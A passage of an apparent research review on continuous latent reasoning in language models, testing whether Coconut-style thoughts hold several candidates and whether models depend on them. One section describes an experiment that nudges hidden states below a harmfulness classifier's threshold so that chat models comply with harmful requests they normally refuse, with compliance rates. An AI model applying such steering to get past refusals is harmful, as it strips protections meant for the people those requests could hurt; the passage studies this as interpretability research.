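The analysis of the last training stage in *Emergence of Superposition* suggests how this could happen. In that analysis, a node's final score is $\mu_A \lambda_v$, which depends on its weight in the last thought, plus a bonus $\mu_R$ if it is one of the candidates. Training drives the ratio of $\mu_R$ to $\mu_A$ to a value that is at most 1 and normally lower. Without thoughts, the answer marker follows the root directly and copies it with a weight of 1. The root then scores $\mu_A$, while each candidate scores only $\mu_R$, so the simplified model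 would answer with the root. If real models fail in a similar way, removing the thoughts disrupts how they select an answer as well as the information they have about the graph.

A better measure would compare only the two candidates' scores, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did when evaluating their fine-tuned models. A two-layer model that depends on its thoughts should then fall to about 50%.

### Do deeper models stop using their thoughts?

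A deeper model could search the graph in a single pass and rely less on continuous thoughts. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with *k* layers, for *k* of at least 3, can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ arrows ahead. This is 3 arrows for four layers, 33 for eight and 513 for twelve, which is far more than any ProsQA problem needs. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that Coconut's training will find them.

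The table shows Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' results for models of different depths, next to a similar comparison from *Emergence of Superposition*.

| Layers | With thoughts, % (Rizvi-Martel) | Without thoughts, % (Rizvi-Martel) | With thoughts, % (*Emergence of Superposition*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 | 13.8 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 96.2 | 16.0 | 97.3 |
| 8 | 95.2 | 53.0 | 96.5 |
| 12 | 91.2 | 34.1 | 67.4 |

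Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take the higher scores without thoughts at 8 and 12 layers as a sign that deeper models learn shortcuts. When they projected these models' thoughts, they found no progression along the route. Nodes unrelated to the current step dominated throughout, and the final answer appeared as early as the second thought.

The accuracies support this only weakly. A model with a working shortcut should score well above 50% without thoughts. The 8-layer model scores 53.0%, which is close to chance, so it may simply have learned to name one of the candidates. The 12-layer model scores lower than that, 57 points below its accuracy with thoughts.

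Results also vary between training runs. Over three runs per depth, removing the thoughts lowered two-layer models' scores by an average of 65.1 points, with a standard deviation of 9.0, so the 81-point drop in the table is larger than average. Four-layer models dropped by 63.7 points on average, but the standard deviation was 23.7 because one model still scored 61.8% without thoughts. The average drop was much smaller at 8 and 12 layers. Deeper models seem to depend less on the thoughts, but three runs per depth are few when a single run can differ this much.

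Training quality matters at least as much as depth for accuracy. The 12-layer model that scored 67.4% in *Emergence of Superposition* used training settings chosen for a two-layer model. With a longer first stage (400 passes instead of 150) and half the learning rate, a 12-layer model reached 99.6%. Depth made the model harder to train but didn't prevent it from learning the task with thoughts. To find out whether depth leads to shortcuts, researchers could remove the thoughts from this better-trained model and compare its scores for the two candidates.

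Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the width of the vectors affects accuracy much more than depth does. In *Emergence of Superposition*, halving the width from 768 to 384 likewise lowered a two-layer model's accuracy from 98.8% to 62.0%. But the narrow model may have needed different training rather than more room. With 40 tokens, the hand-built model needs 120 dimensions for its three blocks of embeddings, plus some for positions, so 384 should be plenty. Halving the learning rate at full width lowered accuracy almost as much, to 62.1%, and a longer first stage of training brought that full-width model back to 97.0%.

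In a four-layer model, the team found the same division of labour as in the two-layer one. The first layer copied the arrows, and from the second layer on, the hidden states pointed towards the reachable nodes. So adding layers, up to four, doesn't seem to replace the superposition.

### Adding a node to a thought

If a trained model follows arrows from whatever nodes its thought contains, adding a node should start a new branch of the search. One researcher tested this on Zhu and colleagues' two-layer model in an exploratory project of about 20 hours. The graphs contained a chain of three arrows leading to the wrong candidate, and the root could not reach any node in the chain. The researcher added the embedding of the chain's first node to an early thought and let the model compute the later thoughts.

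The search continued from the added node. In one example, where the added vector was as long as the thought, later thoughts moved along the chain, but the last thought still had a larger dot product with the right candidate than with the wrong one. Over many graphs, stronger additions could give the wrong candidate the larger dot product on average, but this effect collapsed at still higher strengths.

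This is more direct evidence of search than an unedited model's dot products, because the question stayed the same and the new branch could only have come from the edited thought. It also counts against the idea that these models find the answer in one pass and then only carry it forward.

The researcher cautioned that the effect varied widely from graph to graph, so it was reliable only as an average. The graphs were synthetic and laid out more regularly than the training problems, and the model failed on larger graphs even without an edit. The theory assumes that node embeddings are perpendicular, but some overlapped strongly, and the added node sometimes had a noticeable dot product with the thoughts before any edit. The experiment also compared the candidates' dot products with the last thought but didn't check which answer the model gave. Repeating it on ProsQA's own test problems and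 recording the model's answers would show whether the new branch affects the model's output.

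## Why pretrained models tend to commit to one candidate

Small models trained from scratch can represent several branches in one thought. Pretrained models seem much worse at this. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that this is because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, so the model learns to commit to a single token in its last layers. If they are right, a thought that starts as a mixture of candidates will usually be processed as a single token.

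The tests use Soft Thinking, which feeds probability-weighted blends of word embeddings back into the model. This lets researchers compare the words blended into a thought with what the model does with that thought.

### Blended words in QwQ-32B

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers, solved competition mathematics problems once with blends of up to 15 tokens and once with ordinary words. Every 50 steps, the researchers applied the logit lens to five layers and measured the entropy of the resulting distribution:

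$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 nats when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. If the blends preserved several candidates, they should have produced higher entropy than ordinary words. Blends and ordinary words instead had almost identical entropy across the layers, high in the early and middle layers and close to zero in the last.

Because the two runs could have produced different solutions, the researchers also replaced one blend at a time with its most probable word, kept everything before it the same, and compared the hidden states. The average cosine similarity was 0.996, and it was 0.998 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

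These figures are less informative than they look, because the blends were already close to single words. Their weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a mixture of 96% one word and 4% another. If the two embeddings were perpendicular and equally long, that mixture would have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its top word before reaching the first layer.

Wu and colleagues used more balanced blends. They picked steps where the two most probable tokens led to different continuations and set the weights to 60% and 40%. In the first two or three layers, the logit lens showed predictions that matched both tokens. After that, the first token's predictions dominated and the second's faded.

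### Equal mixtures

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also gave equal weight to the model's own top 3, 10 or 15 candidates. In both Qwen models, the middle layers still processed the blend almost as if it were the top word alone. An equal blend doesn't indicate which word ranked first, but the model may have recomputed this from the earlier positions that produced the ranking, which it can still attend to. Many of the lower-ranked candidates were probably poor continuations, since the model had given them so little probability.

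The main evidence that pretraining causes the collapse comes from Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Each input was the equally weighted average of the embeddings of *k* tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In the pretrained model, entropy fell sharply in the last layers for every *k* tested, while in a copy with random weights it stayed near the maximum. Final-layer entropy fell gradually over the course of training.

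However, the random-weight copy is a poor control because an untrained network spreads its probability over almost the whole vocabulary for any input, even a single ordinary word. An output that preserved an equal mixture of three tokens would have an entropy of about 1.1 nats, while the maximum for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is 10.8. High entropy in the untrained copy therefore doesn't mean that it preserved the mixture.

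Low entropy in the pretrained model doesn't prove that the mixture was lost. The last layer predicts the next token, and different candidates can be followed by the same token. If a full stop usually follows both "terpus" and "dumpus", a model that represents both names could still predict the full stop with high probability. Random tokens also differ from the alternatives in a search, where each candidate makes sense in context.

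### Asking for the colour of a blend

A better test uses meaningful words that lead to different answers. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, blended three words such as "blood", "grass" and "sky" in proportions of 50%, 25% and 25%, and asked for the colour of the result. A model that preserved the mixture would give "red" a probability of 50%. The first word's colour instead received an average probability of 99.5% across six sets of words and ten wordings of the question.

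To find where the mixture was lost, Backour ran 1,000 questions with two-word blends, such as whether a mixture of "lava" and "fridge" is hot or cold. Let $h(w)$ be the hidden state when the first word has weight *w*, so that $h(1)$ and $h(0)$ come from the two pure words. The weight that survives at a given layer is

$$\alpha(w) = \frac{(h(w)-h(0)) \cdot (h(1)-h(0))}{|h(1)-h(0)|^2}$$

Perfect preservation means $\alpha(w) = w$. The table shows a preservation score at the last layer. The score is 1 for perfect preservation and 0 for a model that switches abruptly from one word to the other at 50%. The figures for untrained models are averages over five sets of random weights.

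| Model | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

The architecture distorts mixtures somewhat even without training, but training makes the distortion much worse. The larger models preserve mixtures less well than the smaller ones, so scale alone seems unlikely to fix this.

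This experiment addresses the objection that vocabulary projection misses candidates held in directions far from any word, because $\alpha$ is computed directly from the hidden states. But $\alpha$ only tracks the line between the two pure states, so traces of the second word could survive in other directions. In the colour questions, any such traces had almost no effect on the answer.

Much of the loss in these tests happened early, which counts against the further objection that a model could keep several candidates in its middle layers and commit only at its output. A quarter of the way through Qwen3.5-4B, the score had fallen to 0.507. In Gemma 4 E4B it was 0.385 at that point and recovered slightly to 0.475 by the end. Wu and colleagues' blends also lost their second token after a few layers.

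These results support the idea that pretrained models commit to one candidate, but not the claim that they do so mainly in the last layers. In QwQ-32B, entropy fell in the last layers even when the input was a single ordinary word, with no mixture to lose. The late fall probably shows the model settling on its next word rather than dropping part of its input.

It is also unclear whether next-word prediction causes the distortion. Backour cautions that comparing trained and untrained networks doesn't identify which aspect of training is responsible. A network trained only on whole words might treat a blend of words as the nearest familiar word, whatever its training objective. Small models that first learn written reasoning can still develop superposed thoughts, so training on single next words doesn't always prevent them.

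### How feedback amplifies the leading candidate

Soft Thinking would lose mixtures even if every layer preserved them perfectly, because it passes each prediction through softmax before feeding it back. Backour analyses a blend of two words, A and B. Let *u* be A's weight minus B's, so that *u* is 0 for an equal mixture and 1 for pure A. One step of reasoning then gives

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{b + L\,u_t}{2}\right)$$

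Here *b* is any bias that the two words share, and *L* measures how much their predictions of what comes next differ. If each word makes its own continuation more likely than the other's by the same odds, those odds are $e^L$ to 1 and *b* is zero.

The behaviour changes at *L* = 2, where the odds are about 7.4 to 1. With *L* = 4, a mixture of 60% A and 40% B becomes 69% A after one step, 82% after two and 93% after three. With *L* = 1, A's share instead falls to 55%, 52% and 51%. Both words remain in the mixture, but starting points of 60/40 and 40/60 become indistinguishable.

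Backour measured *L* over 50 steps in two pretrained models and found that it was mostly above 2. When one token has a strong lead, Soft Thinking should behave like greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Wu and colleagues found this in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 72.1% with Soft Thinking, 71.6% with greedy decoding and 78.5% when it randomly sampled ordinary tokens.

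Coconut avoids this problem because it feeds back the hidden state without applying softmax. Its thoughts can still lose candidates inside the layers, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that the late fall in entropy persisted in GPT-2 after Coconut training.

### Training on several paths at once

A different training target might teach a model to hold several candidates if pretraining doesn't. In *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) use a target that specifies which candidates each thought should contain and how much weight each candidate should get.

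One of their tasks gives the model a list of numbers and asks it to put a plus or minus in front of each so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best total is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. Training on every path uses these targets:

| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 50% each on 2 and −2 |
| Thought 2 | 25% each on −3, −1, 1 and 3 |
| Answer | 1 |

Like Soft Thinking, the method uses the model's predicted distribution to average embeddings, then feeds the average back into the model. Training can also use a limited number of paths, those whose totals are closest to zero. With a single path, the method reduces to ordinary written reasoning.

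The models were small GPT-2-style transformers trained from scratch. On lists of four numbers, a two-layer model with 32-dimensional vectors solved 98.9% of problems using the method, compared with 92.6% for Coconut, 84.9% for written reasoning and 68.4% for no reasoning. On a version of ProsQA that supplies the graph in structured form, the method scored 93.4% and Coconut 90.0%.

The best number of paths depended on the width of the vectors. The table gives accuracy on the four-number lists, which have 16 possible paths.

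| Paths in the target | Width 16, % | Width 24, % | Width 32, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 70.4 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 88.3 | 99.0 |
| 8 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| 16 | 55.3 | 96.6 | 98.9 |

At width 16, training on all 16 paths was no better than training on one, but at width 24, training on all 16 gave the best result. Gozeten and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Tracking more paths lets the model commit to one later, but a narrow vector has too few dimensions for them. Their theory gives a similar limit, in which the required width grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates.

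This is good indirect evidence that the thoughts hold several candidates, since it is hard to see why else width would matter in this way. But the experiments score only final answers, and richer targets could also improve these by giving the model more information during training. A direct test would remove −2 from the first thought in the example, which would leave totals of 7, 5, −1 and −3. A model that relies on its thoughts should then change its answer from 1 to 5, while one that recalculates from the question would still answer 1.

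Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers often reduced the number of candidates. In one set of models first trained on single paths, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 52.6% while the entropy of the first thought fell from 0.37 to 0.06. Reinforcement learning can therefore favour commitment, as next-word prediction can.

### Mixtures taken from one written solution

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel reasoning in pretrained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Its method, Latent-SFT, divides a written solution into short stretches. A copy of the model summarises the solution up to the end of each stretch as a distribution over the vocabulary. Training requires that the later steps can be reconstructed from these summaries. The main model then learns to produce the same distributions without seeing the written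 solution.

With this method, Llama-3.2-1B scored 52.4% on GSM8k-Aug using about 13 thoughts, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning using about 70 tokens. Using raw hidden states instead of mixtures of embeddings lowered accuracy to 41.1%. On competition mathematics, with solutions limited to about 4,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.8% with the method and 73.8% with written reasoning.

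Each target comes from a single solution, so whether the thoughts hold rival candidates is a separate question. A mixture can also represent successive words. *MUX* deliberately combines the words in a stretch this way, giving them different weights so that their order can be recovered. If each weight is half the previous one, "5 + 3" becomes 57% "5", 29% "+" and 14% "3". This looks like uncertainty among three tokens but represents one expression. *SuperThoughts* (2026) similarly combines pairs of consecutive tokens.

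To look for rival solutions, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternatives to the reference solutions. They scored each one by how much probability the thoughts gave to its tokens, counting only tokens in a thought's top 100. After converting the scores into shares $P_m$ that add up to 1, they calculated the effective number of solutions:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_m P_m \ln P_m\right)$$

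This measure is 1 if one solution has all the support and 4 if four solutions have equal support. Its average was between 3 and 4, well above the threshold of 1.7 that the researchers had set for parallel reasoning.

The measure has a serious flaw, because it depends only on how evenly support is spread across the solutions. If none of the solutions' tokens appeared in any top 100, every solution would get the same minimal score. $N_{\text{eff}}$ would then equal the number of solutions, which would make the thoughts look perfectly parallel even though they supported none of the solutions.

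Shared tokens cause a similar difficulty. In one math problem, ducks lay 16 eggs, of which the owner eats 3 and bakes with 4. One solution starts with 16 − 3 = 13 and another with 16 − 4 = 12. A thought containing only "16" and a minus sign supports both equally, even though it may represent neither. Repeating the calculation with thoughts from unrelated problems would show how much of the score comes from these effects. If the score remained high after this control, it would show only that the thoughts contain several solutions, since the measure doesn't test whether changing one of them affects the answer.

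Adding more solutions to the training data may not produce parallel reasoning. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which Coconut and CODI did not improve when trained on additional valid solutions to the same problems.

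## Whether fine-tuned models need their thoughts to answer

The number of candidates a thought encodes matters only if the model uses the thought. The paper that introduced Coconut included relevant controls, though they drew little notice. Hao and colleagues trained one GPT-2 model on Coconut's schedule with nothing in place of the deleted reasoning steps, and another with pause tokens there. A pause token is a fixed learned token that gives the model an extra position to compute at, without feeding a hidden state back in as input.

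| GPT-2, accuracy in % | GSM8k | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No schedule, no thoughts | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| No schedule, pause tokens | 16.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| No schedule, thoughts | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Schedule, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Schedule, pause tokens | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Schedule, thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |

On ProsQA, nearly all of Coconut's gain comes from its training schedule, which alone raises accuracy by almost 19 points. Thoughts without the schedule add nothing. Coconut beats the pause-token control by 0.4 points, less than the 0.8-point margin the paper gives for the control's score. On arithmetic, Coconut beats the same control by 10 points. Hao and colleagues remark that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck in the two logic tasks, but that arithmetic demands more of it.

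These controls show that GPT-2 can learn ProsQA without continuous thoughts. A model that had thoughts throughout training might still rely on them, so testing for this requires removing the thoughts from a trained Coconut model.

### Removing the thoughts after training

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave a fine-tuned GPT-2 Coconut model only the question and had it answer at once. Its accuracy on ProsQA was 96.6%, compared with 99.0% with six thoughts. (The pause-token control's 96.6% is a separate result that happens to be the same number.)

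This fits the vocabulary projections by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, in which the final answer scored higher than the other category names from step 0, before the model had received any thoughts as input. In a model that reasons in words, the answer moved ahead only at the end. They conclude that the latent reasoning model finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it from thought to thought.

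The thoughts may still matter for a few problems. The model solved 17 of 500 test problems only when it had its thoughts. On these, the final answer had 25–35% of the probability among category names, and most of the rest went to names unrelated to the current step. Perhaps the thoughts help when the question alone leaves the model unsure. But the net gain was only 2.4 points, or 12 problems, so the model probably also failed about five problems with its thoughts that it could solve without them.

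Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the closing marker early to force the model to answer after zero to five thoughts. They compared each answer with the one the model gives after all six. The *first match* is the smallest number of thoughts that produces the same answer, and the *stable match* is the smallest number after which the answer no longer changes. If a model's answers after zero to six thoughts were 8, 10, 24, 16, 24, 24 and 24, the first match would be two thoughts and the stable match four.

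The table gives the average stable match as a share of the full reasoning. For written reasoning, Dilgren and Wiegreffe removed whole steps.

| Share of reasoning needed for a stable answer, % | Written | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, GPT-2 | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GSM8k, Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| PrOntoQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
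| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On ProsQA, the GPT-2 Coconut model gave the same answer with no thoughts as with six on every problem. The thoughts could still have raised the probability of that answer, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tracked the answer's probability. It stayed near 1 on both logic tasks regardless of the number of thoughts, but on arithmetic it rose with each additional thought.

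They then replaced the thought in each of the six positions with that position's average thought from other problems. Accuracy on the logic tasks changed by at most 0.2 points. On arithmetic, it fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI on GPT-2, and by 5.8 and 25.0 on Llama. Both GPT-2 models scored roughly 10% or less, well below the 16.8% of a GPT-2 model trained to answer directly. These models had evidently moved so much of the calculation into the thoughts that they could no longer answer well without them. The Llama models fell only to about 30%, the same as a Llama model trained to answer directly.

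A model that needs some thoughts may not benefit from more. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut's arithmetic accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% as the number of thoughts rose from 6 to 21. Training may be the cause. Hao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the number of thoughts per reasoning step from zero to two, but with three, the loss jumped sharply when training moved to a new stage, and accuracy fell slightly.

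### Why accuracy seemed to grow with each thought

Hao and colleagues reported that Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA improved as they allowed it more thoughts, but in their test a model with fewer thoughts had to write the remaining steps in words before answering. Each added thought therefore also removed a written step in which the model could invent an arrow or take a wrong turn. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect that the same model would have answered correctly with no thoughts if it had been allowed to answer immediately.

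They also suggest that the leading candidate in Hao and colleagues' analysis of parallel search was just the model's final answer. This doesn't fit the published example about Alex, where the leading name after one thought was "lempus", an intermediate category. But the schedule trains the model to continue a written chain, so it can name an intermediate category there even when it has the answer.

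### One model with three ways of answering

Comparing Coconut with a model that answers directly is not entirely fair, because only Coconut is trained on written solutions. The GPT-2 Coconut models were also trained for 50 passes through the data, against 25 for the models they were compared with. To remove these differences, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a method from Cywinski and colleagues to train each network to answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts, depending on marker tokens placed after the question.

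| Three-mode model, accuracy in % | ProsQA, at once | ProsQA, thoughts | ProsQA, written | GSM8k, at once | GSM8k, thoughts | GSM8k, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 88.2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 |

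On ProsQA, GPT-2 does no better with thoughts than without them if it has trained on written solutions, thoughts, and immediate answers. It then scores 94.2% when answering immediately, compared with 76.0% when it trains only on questions and answers. The written solutions seem to teach the model how the task works, and it can then apply this without reasoning step by step. The result is similar on PrOntoQA, where scores with and without thoughts differ by at most 0.3 points.

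In the arithmetic columns, Coconut on GPT-2 scores no better with thoughts than without them, although overwriting the thoughts of the ordinary Coconut model lowered its score by 26 points. Accuracy with thoughts was also lower after three-mode training, at 22.1% compared with 33.1% for the ordinary model. Three-mode training apparently disrupted the use of thoughts, perhaps because a model that must also answer immediately learns to answer directly and does so even when it has thoughts. The method can therefore make thoughts look useless on a task where they would otherwise help. This is less of a concern for ProsQA, where removal tests on ordinary models support the same conclusion.

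Results also vary between training runs. For CODI on Llama, Cywinski and colleagues measured 41.6% accuracy with thoughts and 36.7% without, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that thoughts slightly reduced accuracy. Both differences are far smaller than the gap of almost 25 points between CODI and a separately trained direct-answer model.

### How to answer without thoughts

In the ProsQA problem about Tom, a model might take a shortcut by working backwards from the options, "lempus" and "scrompus". The only statement ending in "lempus" is "Every brimpus is a lempus". Terpus and gerpus both lead to brimpus, and Tom is a terpus, so getting from "lempus" to Tom takes only three look-ups. The options come after all the statements, so the model can attend to every statement when it reads them, and GPT-2 has 12 layers in which to do the look-ups. Working backwards from "scrompus" leads to rorpus,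 then to shumpus and rempus, and then to Davis and Alex, but never to Tom.

The model may not need a route. Of the problem's 23 statements, 10 connect Tom and the eight categories he belongs to, and 12 connect Davis, Alex and the seven categories around scrompus. Only "Davis is a fompus" links the two groups. A model could answer correctly by working out which option is in Tom's group, ignoring the direction and order of the arrows.

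The program that generates ProsQA problems makes such groups more likely. For 35% of new categories, it rules out any link from the wrong answer's side of the graph, and for another 35%, it rules out any link from the entity's side. Hao and colleagues added this rule to keep the two sides similar in size, so that models couldn't use size as a shortcut. The rule also keeps the sides mostly separate, which may have created a different shortcut.

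PrOntoQA has an even simpler shortcut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that they could solve every problem by always moving to the category with the most outgoing arrows. In one problem, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Vumpus leads to two further categories and lorpus to one, so the rule correctly picks vumpus. A category with more arrows tends to appear more often in the text, so a model could follow the rule largely by counting names.

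### Disturbing thoughts in larger models

The models discussed so far have at most about a billion parameters. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied Coconut to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They trained these models on PrOntoQA with five thoughts and then interfered with either the thoughts or the written reasoning.

One experiment used harmful requests, which the models normally refuse. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the models' hidden states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. While a model was reasoning, they made the smallest change to a hidden state that lowered the classifier's "harmful" score below a threshold. GPT-4o then judged whether the model had complied. In another experiment, they gave the model thoughts or written reasoning from a different question in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

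| Model | Complied after change to thoughts, % | Complied after change to written reasoning, % | MMLU accuracy before and after swapping thoughts, % | Answers changed by swapping thoughts, % | Answers changed by swapping written reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 50.0 | 60.9, 61.0 | 17.9 | 52.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 57.9 | 39.7, 40.6 | 7.8 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6 | 11.9 | 71.3, 69.9 | 11.4 | 62.3 |
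| Falcon 3 7B | 0 | 11.9 | 74.4, 71.0 | 23.1 | 74.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders that carry no information critical to reasoning, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion. The models learned to produce thoughts on PrOntoQA, where even small models don't need them, and the researchers then tested the models on refusals and exam questions. Even if the thoughts do nothing on these tasks, thoughts could still matter on a task where training made them useful.

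The comparison on harmful requests is also uneven. Written reasoning usually has many more positions to alter than the five thoughts do, and the method changes a hidden state only if the classifier rates it as clearly harmful. If the classifier seldom rated the thoughts that way, the researchers seldom changed them, and a low success rate would be weak evidence about the effect of changing one.

The swapping experiment has a clearer result. Replacing Llama 3's thoughts with those from another question changed 17.9% of its answers but left accuracy the same, so about as many answers became right as became wrong. The thoughts had some effect on the answers but didn't help the model find the right ones. Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy much more, to about 25% for Llama 2 and Falcon, the level of guessing among four options. That would happen if a model copied the conclusion of the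 other question's reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on biased data. In one training set, option C was correct 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the resulting model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after unbiased training.

The other training set came from a collection of questions that require combining several facts. Each question followed a passage that was about the correct answer but did not state it. The model trained on this set scored nearly 100% when the test included such passages, 13% when it had no passages, and close to 0% when the passages were about a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

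These effects are large, but they do not show that continuous thoughts make models rely on shortcuts. Almost any model would learn to use a passage that always points to the answer. Zhang and colleagues report that errors caused by the misleading passages rose from 20% after the first epoch, when the model still reasoned in words, to nearly 100% after the second, when training introduced continuous thoughts. By then the model had also had twice as much training on the biased data. Comparison with a model trained for just as long on written reasoning would separate these two possible causes, but the study has no such control.

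### A chess model before and after reinforcement learning

If a model improves after learning to use thoughts, the cause may be what the thoughts compute for each problem, or changes to the weights that would help even without thoughts. Kshirsagar (2026) tested this in *The Weight of Silence* with a chess model based on Qwen3-14B, using training examples that explain each move in five written sections. The first two sections were replaced with four thoughts on a schedule like Coconut's, and reinforcement learning then rewarded good legal moves and penalised illegal ones. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%.

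Kshirsagar interfered with the four thoughts in the same ways before and after reinforcement learning. The last column repeats the test on 1,000 positions instead of 100. (The model's 58% with its own thoughts differs from the 61% because of small numerical differences between runs.)

| What fills the four positions | Legal moves before, % | Legal moves after, % | After, 1,000 positions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
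| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
| One average thought | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of the same size | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

An average thought contains no information about the position on the board, yet it works as well as the model's own thoughts (second row). The improvement from reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the thoughts, since training raised legal moves by 13 points without them and by 10 with them (fourth row).

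The thoughts also hardly differ from board to board. Their average cosine similarity across 100 boards was 0.992, both before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing them with random vectors of the same size had no significant effect, even on 1,000 positions. This suggests that the model doesn't rely on small differences between thoughts, which can exist despite high cosine similarity if the vectors share a large common component.

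A researcher who only replaced the thoughts with zeros would have concluded that the thoughts are essential, but the model probably failed because the input was unlike anything in its training. Padding tokens cause a milder version of the same problem, because the model learned to ignore them and here had to attend to them.

Kshirsagar also argues that reinforcement learning made the model more robust, because it kept 9 of 58 legal moves when zeros replaced its thoughts, compared with 1 of 48 before. But the model lost slightly more legal moves after reinforcement learning (49 against 47), so the claim depends on measuring the proportion kept rather than the number lost.

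All these figures come from a single training run, and the model never became a stronger player. It chose the chess engine's preferred move only 9–10% of the time at every stage. It still writes three sections of explanation after its thoughts, and it may use them to do reasoning that it didn't do in the thoughts.

Switch, a mathematics model that Kshirsagar discusses for comparison, gave a different result. On problems where it had used latent reasoning and answered correctly, replacing its thoughts with random vectors lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, and skipping them lowered it by 19. This fits the pattern in the smaller models, which need their thoughts for arithmetic but not for the logic tasks.

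### Why the thoughts may still matter

ProsQA may be too easy for a 12-layer model. Two-layer models trained from scratch on a similar task lose most of their accuracy without thoughts, presumably because they have too few layers to find the answer in one pass. Deeper models might also need thoughts on a harder task. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model that answered a graph task directly reached only 49.0% accuracy, even though its training moved gradually from easy problems to hard ones. On ProsQA, a training schedule without thoughts was enough to reach 95.5%. Tests of what thoughts contribute would therefore be more informative on the harder graph task.

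Fine-tuned models may also search the graph while they read the question, a possibility that Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge their tests don't rule out. The thoughts would then hold the result of the search rather than carry it out. But a model that had searched the graph should respond when the graph changes, and Coconut seldom did when Jin and colleagues edited ProsQA problems. That looks more like a shortcut based on regularities in the data.

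The most widely applicable objection is that a model can use a thought when it has one, yet have a backup route to the answer when it doesn't. A Coconut model might read "lempus" from its last thought, but fall back on its hidden states at the end of the question whenever the thought is missing or uninformative. Removing or averaging the thoughts would then leave its answers unchanged.

A more decisive test would make the question and the thoughts point to different answers, as Ouali and colleagues did with their twin arithmetic questions. For ProsQA, one could ask about Tom but insert thoughts from a problem whose answer is "scrompus". Even if the model switched its answer to "scrompus", the result would need to be compared with models that have no feedback, such as the matched controls Aswal and colleagues used in their removal tests, because inserting any foreign vector can disturb an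 answer.

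## Whether the decoded patterns cause the answer

Aswal and colleagues copied thoughts between unrelated problems so that the question and the thoughts pointed to different answers. They also looked for the patterns that others had decoded from thoughts, such as search frontiers and intermediate results, in models that never feed thoughts back. Those models showed the same patterns, and the readability of a model's thoughts was a poor guide to how much they affected its answers.

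### The search pattern without feedback

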